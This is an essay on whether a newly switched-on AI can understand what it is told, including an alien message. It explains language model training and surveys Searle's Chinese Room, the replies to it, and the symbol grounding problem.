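# Whether a Newly Built AI Can Understand What It Is Told, Including Concepts Alien to It

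## What does it mean to understand what one is told?

The question of machine understanding is whether an artificial system can grasp what people tell it or can only respond as though it did. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field by Millière and Buckner (2026), recalls that Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, now give fitting answers to most of what people type, and the debate is now about what that behaviour shows.

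Suppose an expedition brings home an alien artifact carrying a message about life on its makers' world. An AI system, fully trained but switched on for the first time this morning, receives the message. In one version of the case, translators have put the message into English except for one word, which they wrote as "veth" because they found no equivalent. One sentence reads "every adult veths before the long cold". In the other version, the AI receives only the raw signal, a long string of pulses. The artifact case is useful because nothing in the AI's training was about that world, so the AI can't simply be repeating what people have written about it.

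### Five achievements under one word

People say "understand" of at least five things that the AI might manage here.

It might find the structure of the signal. In the English version, this means noticing that "veths" is in a verb's position, so vething is something adults do. In the pulses, it means working out where each unit begins and ends, and which groups recur. A typesetter who can't read Hungarian can do this much with a Hungarian text, and even catch misprints.

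To know what a sentence says, one must also know what it is about, what would make it true and what follows from it. This is linguistic understanding, and it comes in degrees. The sentence about vething implies that anyone who was an adult when the last long cold set in had vethed by then. The AI could work that out without knowing what "veth" means.

Someone can follow a sentence and still be wrong about what it refers to. A woman who hears "Alex is in hospital" and thinks of the wrong Alex follows the English and draws the right inferences, but she sends flowers to the wrong house. The AI could make the same mistake with "the long cold", taking it for a winter when its makers meant something that lasts ten thousand years.

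Referring to the right thing takes very little knowledge of it. A child who has only overheard adults say the name "Napoleon" can ask who Napoleon was, and her question is about Napoleon, though she couldn't tell you one fact about him. She lacks the ability to explain and predict. According to *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, the philosopher James Woodward ties that ability to questions of the form "what if things had been different?" For the AI, such questions would include what happens to an adult who fails to veth, and whether vething would go on if the cold stopped coming.

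Another kind of understanding is knowing what an experience is like. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may know the dictionary definition and predict quite well how people in love behave, but her mother means that she has never been in love. An AI could likewise get every prediction about vething right and have no idea what it is like to veth, and neither would any human reader of the message. The five kinds of understanding don't form a strict order, since a toddler with toothache knows what it is like but can't explain anything about it.

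### Being about something

Several of these achievements depend on what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. The term has no special connection to doing things on purpose. Unlike a puddle, a belief that rain is coming has this property, because it is about the weather. Resembling something isn't enough to be about it. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls over sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing about him or about lines.

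Some things have meaning only because people give it to them. A red traffic light means "stop" because drivers and the law treat it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A driver's thought that she has to stop seems to have its meaning without anyone interpreting it, which they call original intentionality. John Searle, who denied that running a program could ever amount to understanding, held that computers have only derived intentionality.

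The content of a thought, sentence or internal state is what it expresses or represents, and this determines what would make it correct. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's nervous system that flies usually trigger, but bees occasionally do too. If the state's content is "fly", the frog is mistaken when a bee triggers it. If the content is "fly or bee", the frog is never mistaken, because anything that triggers the state counts as correct. This is a problem for theories that define a state's content as whatever causes it, because a state that can't be wrong about anything hardly represents anything.

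Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it picks out. "Istanbul" and "the largest city in Turkey" refer to the same city but differ in content, and a person can believe something under one description and doubt it under the other.

### How a language model is built

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable" split into "un", "believ" and "able". A program derives the set of tokens from a body of text before training starts, and the set stays fixed after that. "Veth" would probably have no token of its own, so the model would receive it as two or three fragments it had seen in other words.

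The model itself is a neural network, layers of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a number, its weight. Given a run of tokens, the network computes for every token in its stock the probability that it comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. In training, the penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Pretraining repeats this procedure over a body of writing and code that often contains trillions of words. To produce text, the network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

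Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but poor at answering people. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that the public hardly noticed GPT-3 but was astonished by ChatGPT, a further-trained version of it. The difference comes from post-training, in which developers train the base model on examples of questions with good answers, then on people's rankings of its replies, and, for the most advanced models, also on writing out a chain of reasoning before the answer.

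Many people infer from this description that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore can't understand, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, which adjusts the model for ends other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. A pupil whose tutor cared only about the French exam may come away speaking French or just knowing exam tricks, and you have to examine the pupil, not the tutor's aim, to find out which. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) takes the reduction one step further. Someone could say that the model doesn't even predict words but only crunches numbers, and that description plainly leaves something out.

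A model's predictions can also become actions. When it is connected to tools and receives their results, the next token may be part of a command to a database. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites an early system of this kind, GeneGPT, which scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The underlying model's training objective gave no reason to expect that result. But the reply to the fallacy only reopens the question of whether such a system understands, because a system that does more than predict tokens may still fall well short of understanding them.

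### What "newly built" can mean

An engineer might call a network "newly built" before it has been trained. Its weights are then random numbers, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in the Harvard Gazette. It would answer both the alien message and an ordinary one with noise, so there is little doubt that it understands neither.

The AI in the artifact case is new in a different way. Its training is over and its operators have just switched it on. It has not yet talked to anyone or done anything, but its weights were shaped by more text than any person could read in a lifetime. No human has ever had an adult's command of a language but no past in which to have used it.

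Someone who opens a fresh chat with a model that has been in service for months may also be meeting something new. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's attempts to say what exactly one is talking to. He rejects the model itself, meaning the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. He also rejects any particular machine, because a data centre in New York may compute one reply and another in Texas the next. A better candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. When a service switches models halfway through a chat, Chalmers counts the whole linked sequence as one individual, while *Where is the Mind?* would rather accept more than one mind in the conversation. On either view, a new reader comes into existence every time somebody pastes the alien message into an empty window, although what that reader brings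 to the message was already in the weights.

### How researchers divide

In a 2022 survey, researchers in language technology split evenly on whether models trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete survey responses from researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% of respondents marked language understanding as something current systems lacked, although no more than 29% would call those systems intelligent.

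Højer and colleagues read the 36% as a change since 2022. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it. The two surveys asked different people different questions. Leaving a box unticked also does not necessarily mean believing the opposite, since 47% of respondents did not mark embodiment as lacking either, though the systems have no bodies. The survey let respondents use their own definitions of language understanding, so people inside and outside the 36% may agree on every fact about a given model.

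Chen and colleagues sort definitions of understanding by what they require. Some require the right internal model of the subject, while others require an ability, which shows in performance. Either kind may add a requirement about experience or about history, meaning that the system must have acquired its model or ability through contact with the thing in question. They imagine four scientists debating whether an AI understands anxiety, each with evidence of one of these kinds. The scientists could accept all of one another's data and still disagree, because they mean different things by "understand".

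Published arguments sometimes address different questions in this way. *Large language models have learned to use language* judges models by their use of language. It argues that learning a language from data works, and that children too speak skilfully long before they can say which sentences are grammatical. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain attitudes, including intentions to communicate, and that models have none. It grants that the outputs are fluent and useful. The two conclusions are compatible. It remains disputed whether meaning requires such intentions and whether models lack them. The grounding problem, the worry that a system trained only on text never connects its words with things, also remains in dispute.

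Other disagreements are partly factual, even though they look verbal. Chen and colleagues describe two programs that say how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements and scores 83% on a test. The other computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. Someone who judges understanding by ability would say the table understands falling better, while someone who judges it by what is inside the program would choose the formula. But only the formula can answer for a time that isn't in the table, so a harder test can persuade the first person to choose the formula too, without anyone changing what they mean by "understand".

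Much of the evidence that could do this is still missing for language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on linguistic understanding by what it examines. It reports a great deal of research on how models behave, a growing amount on what information their internal states carry, and little on whether the models use that information. It lists no studies of linguistic understanding in models that work as agents, acting on their surroundings and adapting to the results.

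## Does the Chinese Room show that no program can understand?

Research on whether language models understand usually assumes that a program could. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good its answers are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his thought experiment is probably the most discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence in 1950. If Searle was right, the AI in the artifact case could explain vething perfectly without its program giving it any understanding of the message.

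### Searle in the room

Searle had in mind the modest programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale in the 1970s to answer questions about simple stories. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer no, although nothing in the story settles it. Schank's programs could give such answers because they had a stored description, called a script, of what usually happens in restaurants.

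Searle objected to strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of programs as a tool for studying the mind. He was careful not to attribute the strong claim to Schank, whose standard for understanding was lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank as writing in 1978 that his program understood a story if it could build a chain of causes linking the events. In 2015 Schank denied that any computer understands what you tell it.

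In the thought experiment, Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which he uses to work out which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. After a while he is so quick and the rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers. From outside, both sets of answers look equally competent, but he understands only the English.

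The argument has two premises:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

If both are true, strong AI is false. That conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. Searle denied that anything could understand solely because it runs a program. The same program could run on things that plainly understand nothing, and he cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's design for a computer made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle still held that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too.

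It seems clear that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese, though a few critics have disputed this. Some objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, but said that he understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. The philosopher Larry Hauser suggested that Searle might understand Chinese without being aware of it. After some years in the room, he might know a good deal about which symbols go together, as a typesetter can with Hungarian without knowing the language. But if someone asked him in English whether the man in the Chinese story ate his hamburger, he would have no idea, even though he could answer the same question in Chinese.

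### Who is supposed to understand?

The premise about what strong AI promises is easier to attack, because it depends on what counts as the system. Critics at Berkeley told Searle that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle wondered how anyone not in the grip of an ideology could believe this of a man and some bits of paper.

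But wholes often do things that none of their parts do. In "The Game", a 1961 Russian short story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. Each does small calculations on numbers from one neighbour and passes the results to another. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes, much as Searle would, that this wasn't thinking. But the students did translate the sentence together, though none of them did it alone, so the fact that a system's parts can't do something doesn't show that the system can't.

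Searle's better answer was to imagine the man memorising the rules and the symbols, doing all the calculations in his head and leaving the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system can't understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of him.

That last step doesn't hold in general. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball. Most people who can catch couldn't solve those equations on paper, so a part of a person can do something that the person can't.

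Searle also objected that his critics' only reason for crediting the memorised system with understanding was that its answers were good, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute. By that standard, he added, his stomach might understand things too, because someone could describe digestion as information processing and treat what goes in and comes out as messages. The stomach is a poor comparison, because anyone who wanted to read its output as answers about hamburgers would have to invent a new code to fit each meal, while the people outside the room read the answers with the Chinese they already know. But Searle was right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think that anything in the room understands.

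Some critics think the running program creates a new mind, much as a running video game creates characters, and that this mind understands Chinese, rather than the man or the system. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. The computer scientist John McCarthy made an early version of it in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he compares the man who has memorised the rules to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Jekyll understands Chinese even though Hyde doesn't, provided that Jekyll meets any other conditions for understanding.

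The philosopher David Cole made the idea more concrete by imagining that people ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be true of Searle. If the program can also answer in Korean, the Korean answers may include different memories and a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence that nobody there understands it.

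Cole's "if" is important, because a novelist can give a character a height, a breakfast and a set of opinions quite unlike her own without creating a second mind. The virtual mind reply shows that "nothing here understands Chinese" doesn't follow from "Searle doesn't understand Chinese", but it doesn't show that a second mind exists. The physicist Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a person could, by carrying out a procedure, bring about an understanding of which he was unaware. It may be implausible, but that doesn't prove it impossible. In the artifact case, the candidate for understanding is the model rather than the chips it runs on, and Searle's failure to learn Chinese doesn't settle whether the model understands anything.

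### A body and a brain for the room

Other researchers at Yale granted that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but said it would have genuine understanding if it were put in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols. He added that anyone who thinks the computer needs a camera has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding.

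Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the theory that thinking is computation, agreed with Searle that a program alone isn't enough for understanding, but thought Searle had dismissed the robot too quickly. A man shuffling symbols in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between hamburgers and the word for them, but that doesn't mean every kind is wrong. Nobody knew what the right kind was, and the problem of finding it later became known as the grounding problem.

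Another proposal was to copy, nerve cell by nerve cell, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Searle imagined doing this with water pipes. The man in the room opens and closes valves according to his rules, each junction of the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and once the right valves have opened, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could carry out the whole process in his imagination. In his view, simulating the pattern of firing leaves out the brain's power to cause thoughts, which is what matters.

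In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. Nobody can report from inside a system of pipes, so the claim that the pipes understand nothing rests on how unlikely it seems that they could. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also pointed out an uncomfortable consequence of Searle's view. If surgeons replaced your brain cells one by one with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the cells did, you would go on talking as before. But if Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything by what you said, and nobody around you would notice.

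When critics combined their proposals into a robot with a simulated brain that behaved just like a person, Searle agreed that anyone who met it would think it had a mind. But he thought they should give up that belief once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

### Other people and extraterrestrials

If good behaviour can't show that a robot understands, one can fairly ask how anyone knows that other people do. Searle thought this question missed the point. He was asking what we credit people with when we say that they understand, and he thought the room showed that this can't be computation alone. He wrote that we credit apes and dogs with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

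We might have only behaviour to go on when judging whether visitors from another planet understand us. Searle allowed that Martians could have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He called this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. A botanist can measure whether a plant makes sugar, but Searle didn't say what to measure in a Martian, because he didn't say which properties of the brain produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it may be risky to offend extraterrestrials by waiting for a brain scan or a post-mortem before crediting them with understanding.

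The makers of the alien artifact are a harder case because they left a message but no bodies. On Searle's view, their sentence about the long cold meant something to them if they were organisms with the right sort of brains. If they were machines that only ran programs, it never meant anything to anyone, even though every pulse in the signal is the same.

Some critics find it hard to see how understanding in Searle's sense could have evolved. A creature that behaved exactly as if it understood would survive and reproduce just as well as one that really did, so natural selection couldn't have favoured understanding over its imitation. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because selection may have favoured certain behaviour, and understanding may simply be how brains like ours produce it.

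### How far to trust the intuition

The philosopher Ned Block wrote in 1980 that Searle's argument gets its force from the intuition that certain things don't think, and that such intuitions can be wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker later recalled a science-fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that humans think.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who draw heavily on neuroscience, made the same point with a magnet. Suppose someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of electromagnetic waves, but those from a hand-held magnet oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Pinker thinks Searle likewise slowed computation until it no longer looks like understanding. A modern language model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly one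 multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second, Searle would take more than three thousand years to produce a single token.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that works things out too late dies. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems right about understanding. If we met extraterrestrials who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

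The magnet example shows only that Searle's intuition could be mistaken. Physicists had independent evidence about light, and nobody has a comparable theory of understanding to use against him. Still, he relies on intuition for two different claims. The first is that he himself wouldn't understand Chinese, which we could check by asking him in English. The second is that nothing else in the room would understand it, which has little support except that the alternative seems odd.

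### Recipes and cakes

Searle came to regard the room as an illustration of a more general argument, which he set out in 1984:

1. Programs are purely syntactic. Their rules pick out symbols by their form and never by their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Syntax by itself doesn't amount to meaning and isn't sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves don't amount to minds and aren't sufficient for them.

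Searle wrote in 1992 that a program can't constitute a mind, and that this "follows immediately" from what programs and minds are (quoted in Shaffer 2009). It does follow if syntax isn't sufficient for meaning. But his support for that premise was the Chinese Room itself, so a reader who thinks the running system might understand has no reason yet to accept the premise.

The claim that programs are purely syntactic also overlooks what happens when a computer runs them. David Chalmers parodied the argument by applying it to baking. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe physically changes flour and butter into something crumbly, even though the recipe itself isn't crumbly. Similarly, a program on a shelf causes nothing, but a computer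 running it is an intricate physical system in which some voltages cause others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a toaster, which could be described as rewriting 0s as 1s when it turns a light square dark, but which still physically makes toast.

Searle can answer that he always meant a running program, since in 1980 he already wrote of instantiating a program, which means running it. Chalmers's cake analogy also helps Searle as much as it helps Chalmers. Someone who follows the recipe with plaster instead of flour has followed its form without making a cake. The ingredients matter, and Searle complained that, on the strong AI view, they are irrelevant. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

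In the 1990s he went further and claimed that whether something runs a program at all depends on who is looking. There must be some pattern in the molecules of his wall, he said, with the same structure as the word processor Wordstar. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, answers with a definition of what it takes to run, or implement, a program. A simple program consists of rules of the form

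(S, I) → (S′, O′)

where S is an internal state, I an input, S′ the next state and O′ an output. A physical system implements the program if its states, inputs and outputs can stand for those in the rules in such a way that, for every rule, being in S and receiving I would reliably cause it to go into S′ and produce O′. A turnstile implements the rule (locked, coin) → (unlocked, click) because a coin would unlock it whenever it was locked. It isn't enough that some molecules in a wall were in one arrangement at noon and another a minute later. A program whose state has a thousand components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The system must obey the rule for every one of them, including those it never enters, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if a wall did.

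Chalmers answers the rainstorm comparison by separating properties that depend on what a thing is made of from those that depend only on how its parts affect one another. If you replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that kept the same pattern of cause and effect, it would eventually stop digesting food. Digestion therefore depends on what the parts are made of, and so does being a rainstorm. Chalmers calls a property that survives all such replacements an organizational invariant. He argues that having a mind is one, so a computer with the same causal pattern as a brain would have a mind, not just simulate one.

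For belief and learning, Chalmers relies on the view that such states are defined by their causes and effects, except for whatever depends on the person's surroundings. Conscious experience needs another argument. Suppose that replacing part of your brain with an equivalent silicon circuit would turn your experience of red into one of blue. Surgeons install the circuit next to the original, with a switch between them. Each time they flip it, the colour you experience changes. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of your brain, so you never say or do anything different, and you can't form the thought that something strange has happened. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that systems with the same causal pattern have the same experience.

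Searle could reject the assumption that noticing a change is nothing more than a change in processing. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, rejects the conclusion more directly and holds that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only programs that reproduce the fine causal structure of a brain. A language model doesn't, so anyone who claims that it understands needs a separate argument.

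### When nobody wrote the rule book

Schank's team wrote its scripts by hand, but training produced the rules a language model uses to answer. Some recent critics think this difference is where Searle's argument fails.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* declares the argument dead. Its case starts from the fact that models represent words as long lists of numbers. In a toy version with two scales, for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), and words with related meanings lie close together. On this account, a model that represents words this way has semantics as well as syntax. If its makers also connect it to a camera, it can identify an apple in your hand.

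But if Searle had these lists in the room, he could work out that the symbol at (8, 3) is nearer to the one at (5, 2) than to the one at (10, 10), and still not know that any of them is an animal, because we named the scales and nobody has told him the names. The camera is a version of the robot reply, which he answered in 1980. Nonzero's more promising suggestion is to define understanding as the use of structures comparable to those in a human brain when a person understands something. On that definition, what the man in the room knows no longer matters, and evidence from inside a model becomes relevant. This replaces Searle's question with a different one, though it may well be a better one.

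Kim makes a weaker claim in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, which is that the Chinese Room's persuasiveness depends on the technology it describes. The trolley problem, where you can save five people by sacrificing one, is much the same if the trolley becomes a self-driving car. But Kim thinks people find the Chinese Room persuasive because they picture a man leafing through a fixed rule book in which "mountain" and "river" have no systematic connection. Training gives a network many connections between such words, so the picture no longer fits. Kim doesn't claim that this refutes Searle, and it doesn't. Searle wrote that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing, and a trained network on an ordinary computer is a formal program. His conclusion may just look less obvious when the program is so unlike the rule book he described.

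Training matters more to Searle's claim that computers have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who program and use them. That was plausible for Schank's scripts, since Schank knew what a restaurant was. No programmer meant anything by a particular weight in a language model. But its users understand the English it produces, so Searle could say that they supply the meaning.

No human can read the raw alien signal. Suppose that the AI gets steadily better at predicting later parts of the signal from earlier ones, and that one of its internal states turns out to occur exactly where the message is about vething. Nobody on Earth, including the AI's users, could have given that state its meaning, because nobody knew what vething was. Searle might say that the state gets its meaning from the aliens, as a copy of an inscription in a lost language still means what the carver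 meant. Or he might say that it means nothing yet, since a tree's rings also match the years and the tree doesn't understand anything about them. To answer him, one would have to say what the AI does with its state that a tree doesn't do with its rings.

Searle died in September 2025. Awwad writes in the obituary *John Searle (1932-2025)* that Searle's career ended before he could comment explicitly on recent developments in AI. Awwad applies the Chinese Room argument to language models on Searle's behalf and concludes that, despite their sophistication, they work without genuine understanding. This restates Searle's position but does not address the objections to it.

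In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that a system can't generate meaning of its own just by following formal procedures. This is the central claim of the Chinese Room, though he says he isn't trying to revive that argument. He imagines a model trained on a huge body of grammatical nonsense. It would be fluent too, so he is right that fluency alone can't show that a model has picked up any meaning. But a model trained on real text can tell you whether the man with the burned hamburger ate it, and the nonsense model couldn't. The example therefore doesn't show that the two models have learned the same kind of thing.

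### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle's original 1980 article was about understanding and intentionality. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as a demonstration that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The 1980 article does mention consciousness in passing, when Searle remarks that other kinds of chemistry might produce it, so Nonzero's claim that it never does isn't quite correct. But the 1980 argument doesn't rely on consciousness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument doesn't directly support the later conclusion.

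The connection came from Searle's view that a state can have original intentionality, or be about something in its own right, only if it is conscious or could become so. In 2013 the philosopher Terry Horgan took this to be the real lesson of the Chinese Room. On his view, original intentionality requires states with a felt character, and that felt character is already about something. Hearing "the hamburger is burned" feels different if you know English than if you don't, and for someone like Horgan this difference isn't a by-product of understanding the sentence. If he is right, an AI that felt nothing could have only derived intentionality, however well it predicted what adults do before the long cold.

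One difficulty is that a person's experience could fail to match their competence. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If everything else you say afterwards fits 5 and 7, it seems more natural to say that you understood the question and had a peculiar experience than that you misunderstood it and were lucky. Horgan's supporters could reply that nobody is ever in such a state, and that anyone who was would be too confused to count as competent. People also say that a toddler or a dog understands a few words without first deciding what it feels.

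*Understanding without Consciousness*, a February 2026 preprint by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, argues that Searle's followers confuse meaning with the experience of meaning. For example, once Évariste Galois and others had arrived at the idea of a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules, many things were true of groups that no mathematician had yet thought of. They argue that this structural kind of meaning doesn't need anyone to be conscious of it, and that language models work with it when they respond to how concepts relate to each other. They agree with Searle that his original room doesn't understand Chinese, and attribute this to a rule book too primitive to model such relations.

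The appeal to Galois only partly supports the claim that a model understands. The symmetries of a salt crystal form a group, but the crystal doesn't understand group theory. Similarly, the existence of a structure of meanings doesn't establish that the model uses it as someone who understands would, which is what the claim requires.

Even if understanding requires consciousness, consciousness may not be enough for it. Krzanowski describes a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is awake and acts on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the copier doesn't mean anything by it. Similarly, Searle is conscious throughout his time in the room but learns no Chinese. An AI could therefore experience the alien pulses vividly and have no idea what they were about. Horgan can accept all this, because he holds that meaning requires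 a particular kind of experience, not that any experience is enough.

In Krzanowski's view, the copier lacks commitment. Someone who understands a statement takes it to be true or false and can recognise a mistake about it. Suppose the AI takes the long cold for a winter, reads further on that it lasted ten thousand years, and corrects its translation. That looks very much like recognising a mistake. Krzanowski would deny that it is, because a model's training optimises the probability of text and not its truth. But this argument is close to the redescription fallacy, since it relies only on the system's training objective. To find out whether the AI recognised its mistake, one would have to know what led it to correct the translation.

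## Can a system trained on text refer to the world?

When the AI in the artifact case takes the long cold for a winter, it makes a mistake only if its words refer to something on the aliens' world. Otherwise, later changing "winter" to "ice age" doesn't correct anything. Almost all of the AI's evidence is text, and critics of language models doubt that text alone can connect words with things.

### The dictionary and the octopus

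In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that people read into them. He compared the computer's position to that of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of other shapes, and looking those up leads to more shapes and eventually back to the first one. The learner could memorise the whole dictionary without learning that any of the shapes stands for a horse.

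The example resembles Searle's Chinese Room. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad was asking whether the symbols could mean anything, regardless of whether the system understood them. He was also concerned only with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, a narrower target than Searle's, and he thought the problem had a solution.

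*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, observes that a reader can escape the circle of dictionary definitions by learning enough of the defining words in some other way. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold" and "cold" as "not hot". A reader who knows "not" and learns "hot" by touching a stove can then learn "cold" from the dictionary. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) asks how many words a reader has to learn outside the dictionary before definitions can supply the rest. Both papers assume that the reader ultimately learns those first words through the senses and body.

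Harnad proposed linking symbols to two kinds of internal state. One kind copies what an object projects onto the senses, and the other detects features that the members of a category share. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only ties one internal state to another and doesn't explain what makes the sensory state about an object, such as a horse.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models, arguing that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that they defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They illustrated their argument with a story.

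Bender and Koller imagine two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands who talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. When the other castaway invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what her friend thinks, the octopus can only send the sort of vague praise that used to follow similar messages, because it has never come across a coconut or a rope. Later she telegraphs that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here, because a useful answer would require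 connecting words with the things they stand for.

Language models have since handled both requests. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies about coconut catapults, and a current model will suggest how to turn sticks into a spear or how to back away from the bear. The comparison is a little unfair to Bender and Koller, since the octopus had heard only two people chatting, while a model has read a great deal about rope and bears. But they also predicted that a model's use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone who means what they say, and on requests like these, training on more text has made the two harder to tell apart.

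Their claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, and the octopus still doesn't seem to mean anything by "coconut". If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of it, it couldn't tell which one it had been discussing. Its advice works because the castaway knows what the words stand for.

Researchers also use the word "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

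| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | a word or internal state with the thing it picks out |
| Sensorimotor | a word with sights, sounds and movements stored in the same system |
| Relational | a word with other words |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word, so that they mean the same by it |
| Epistemic | a word with a stored body of facts |

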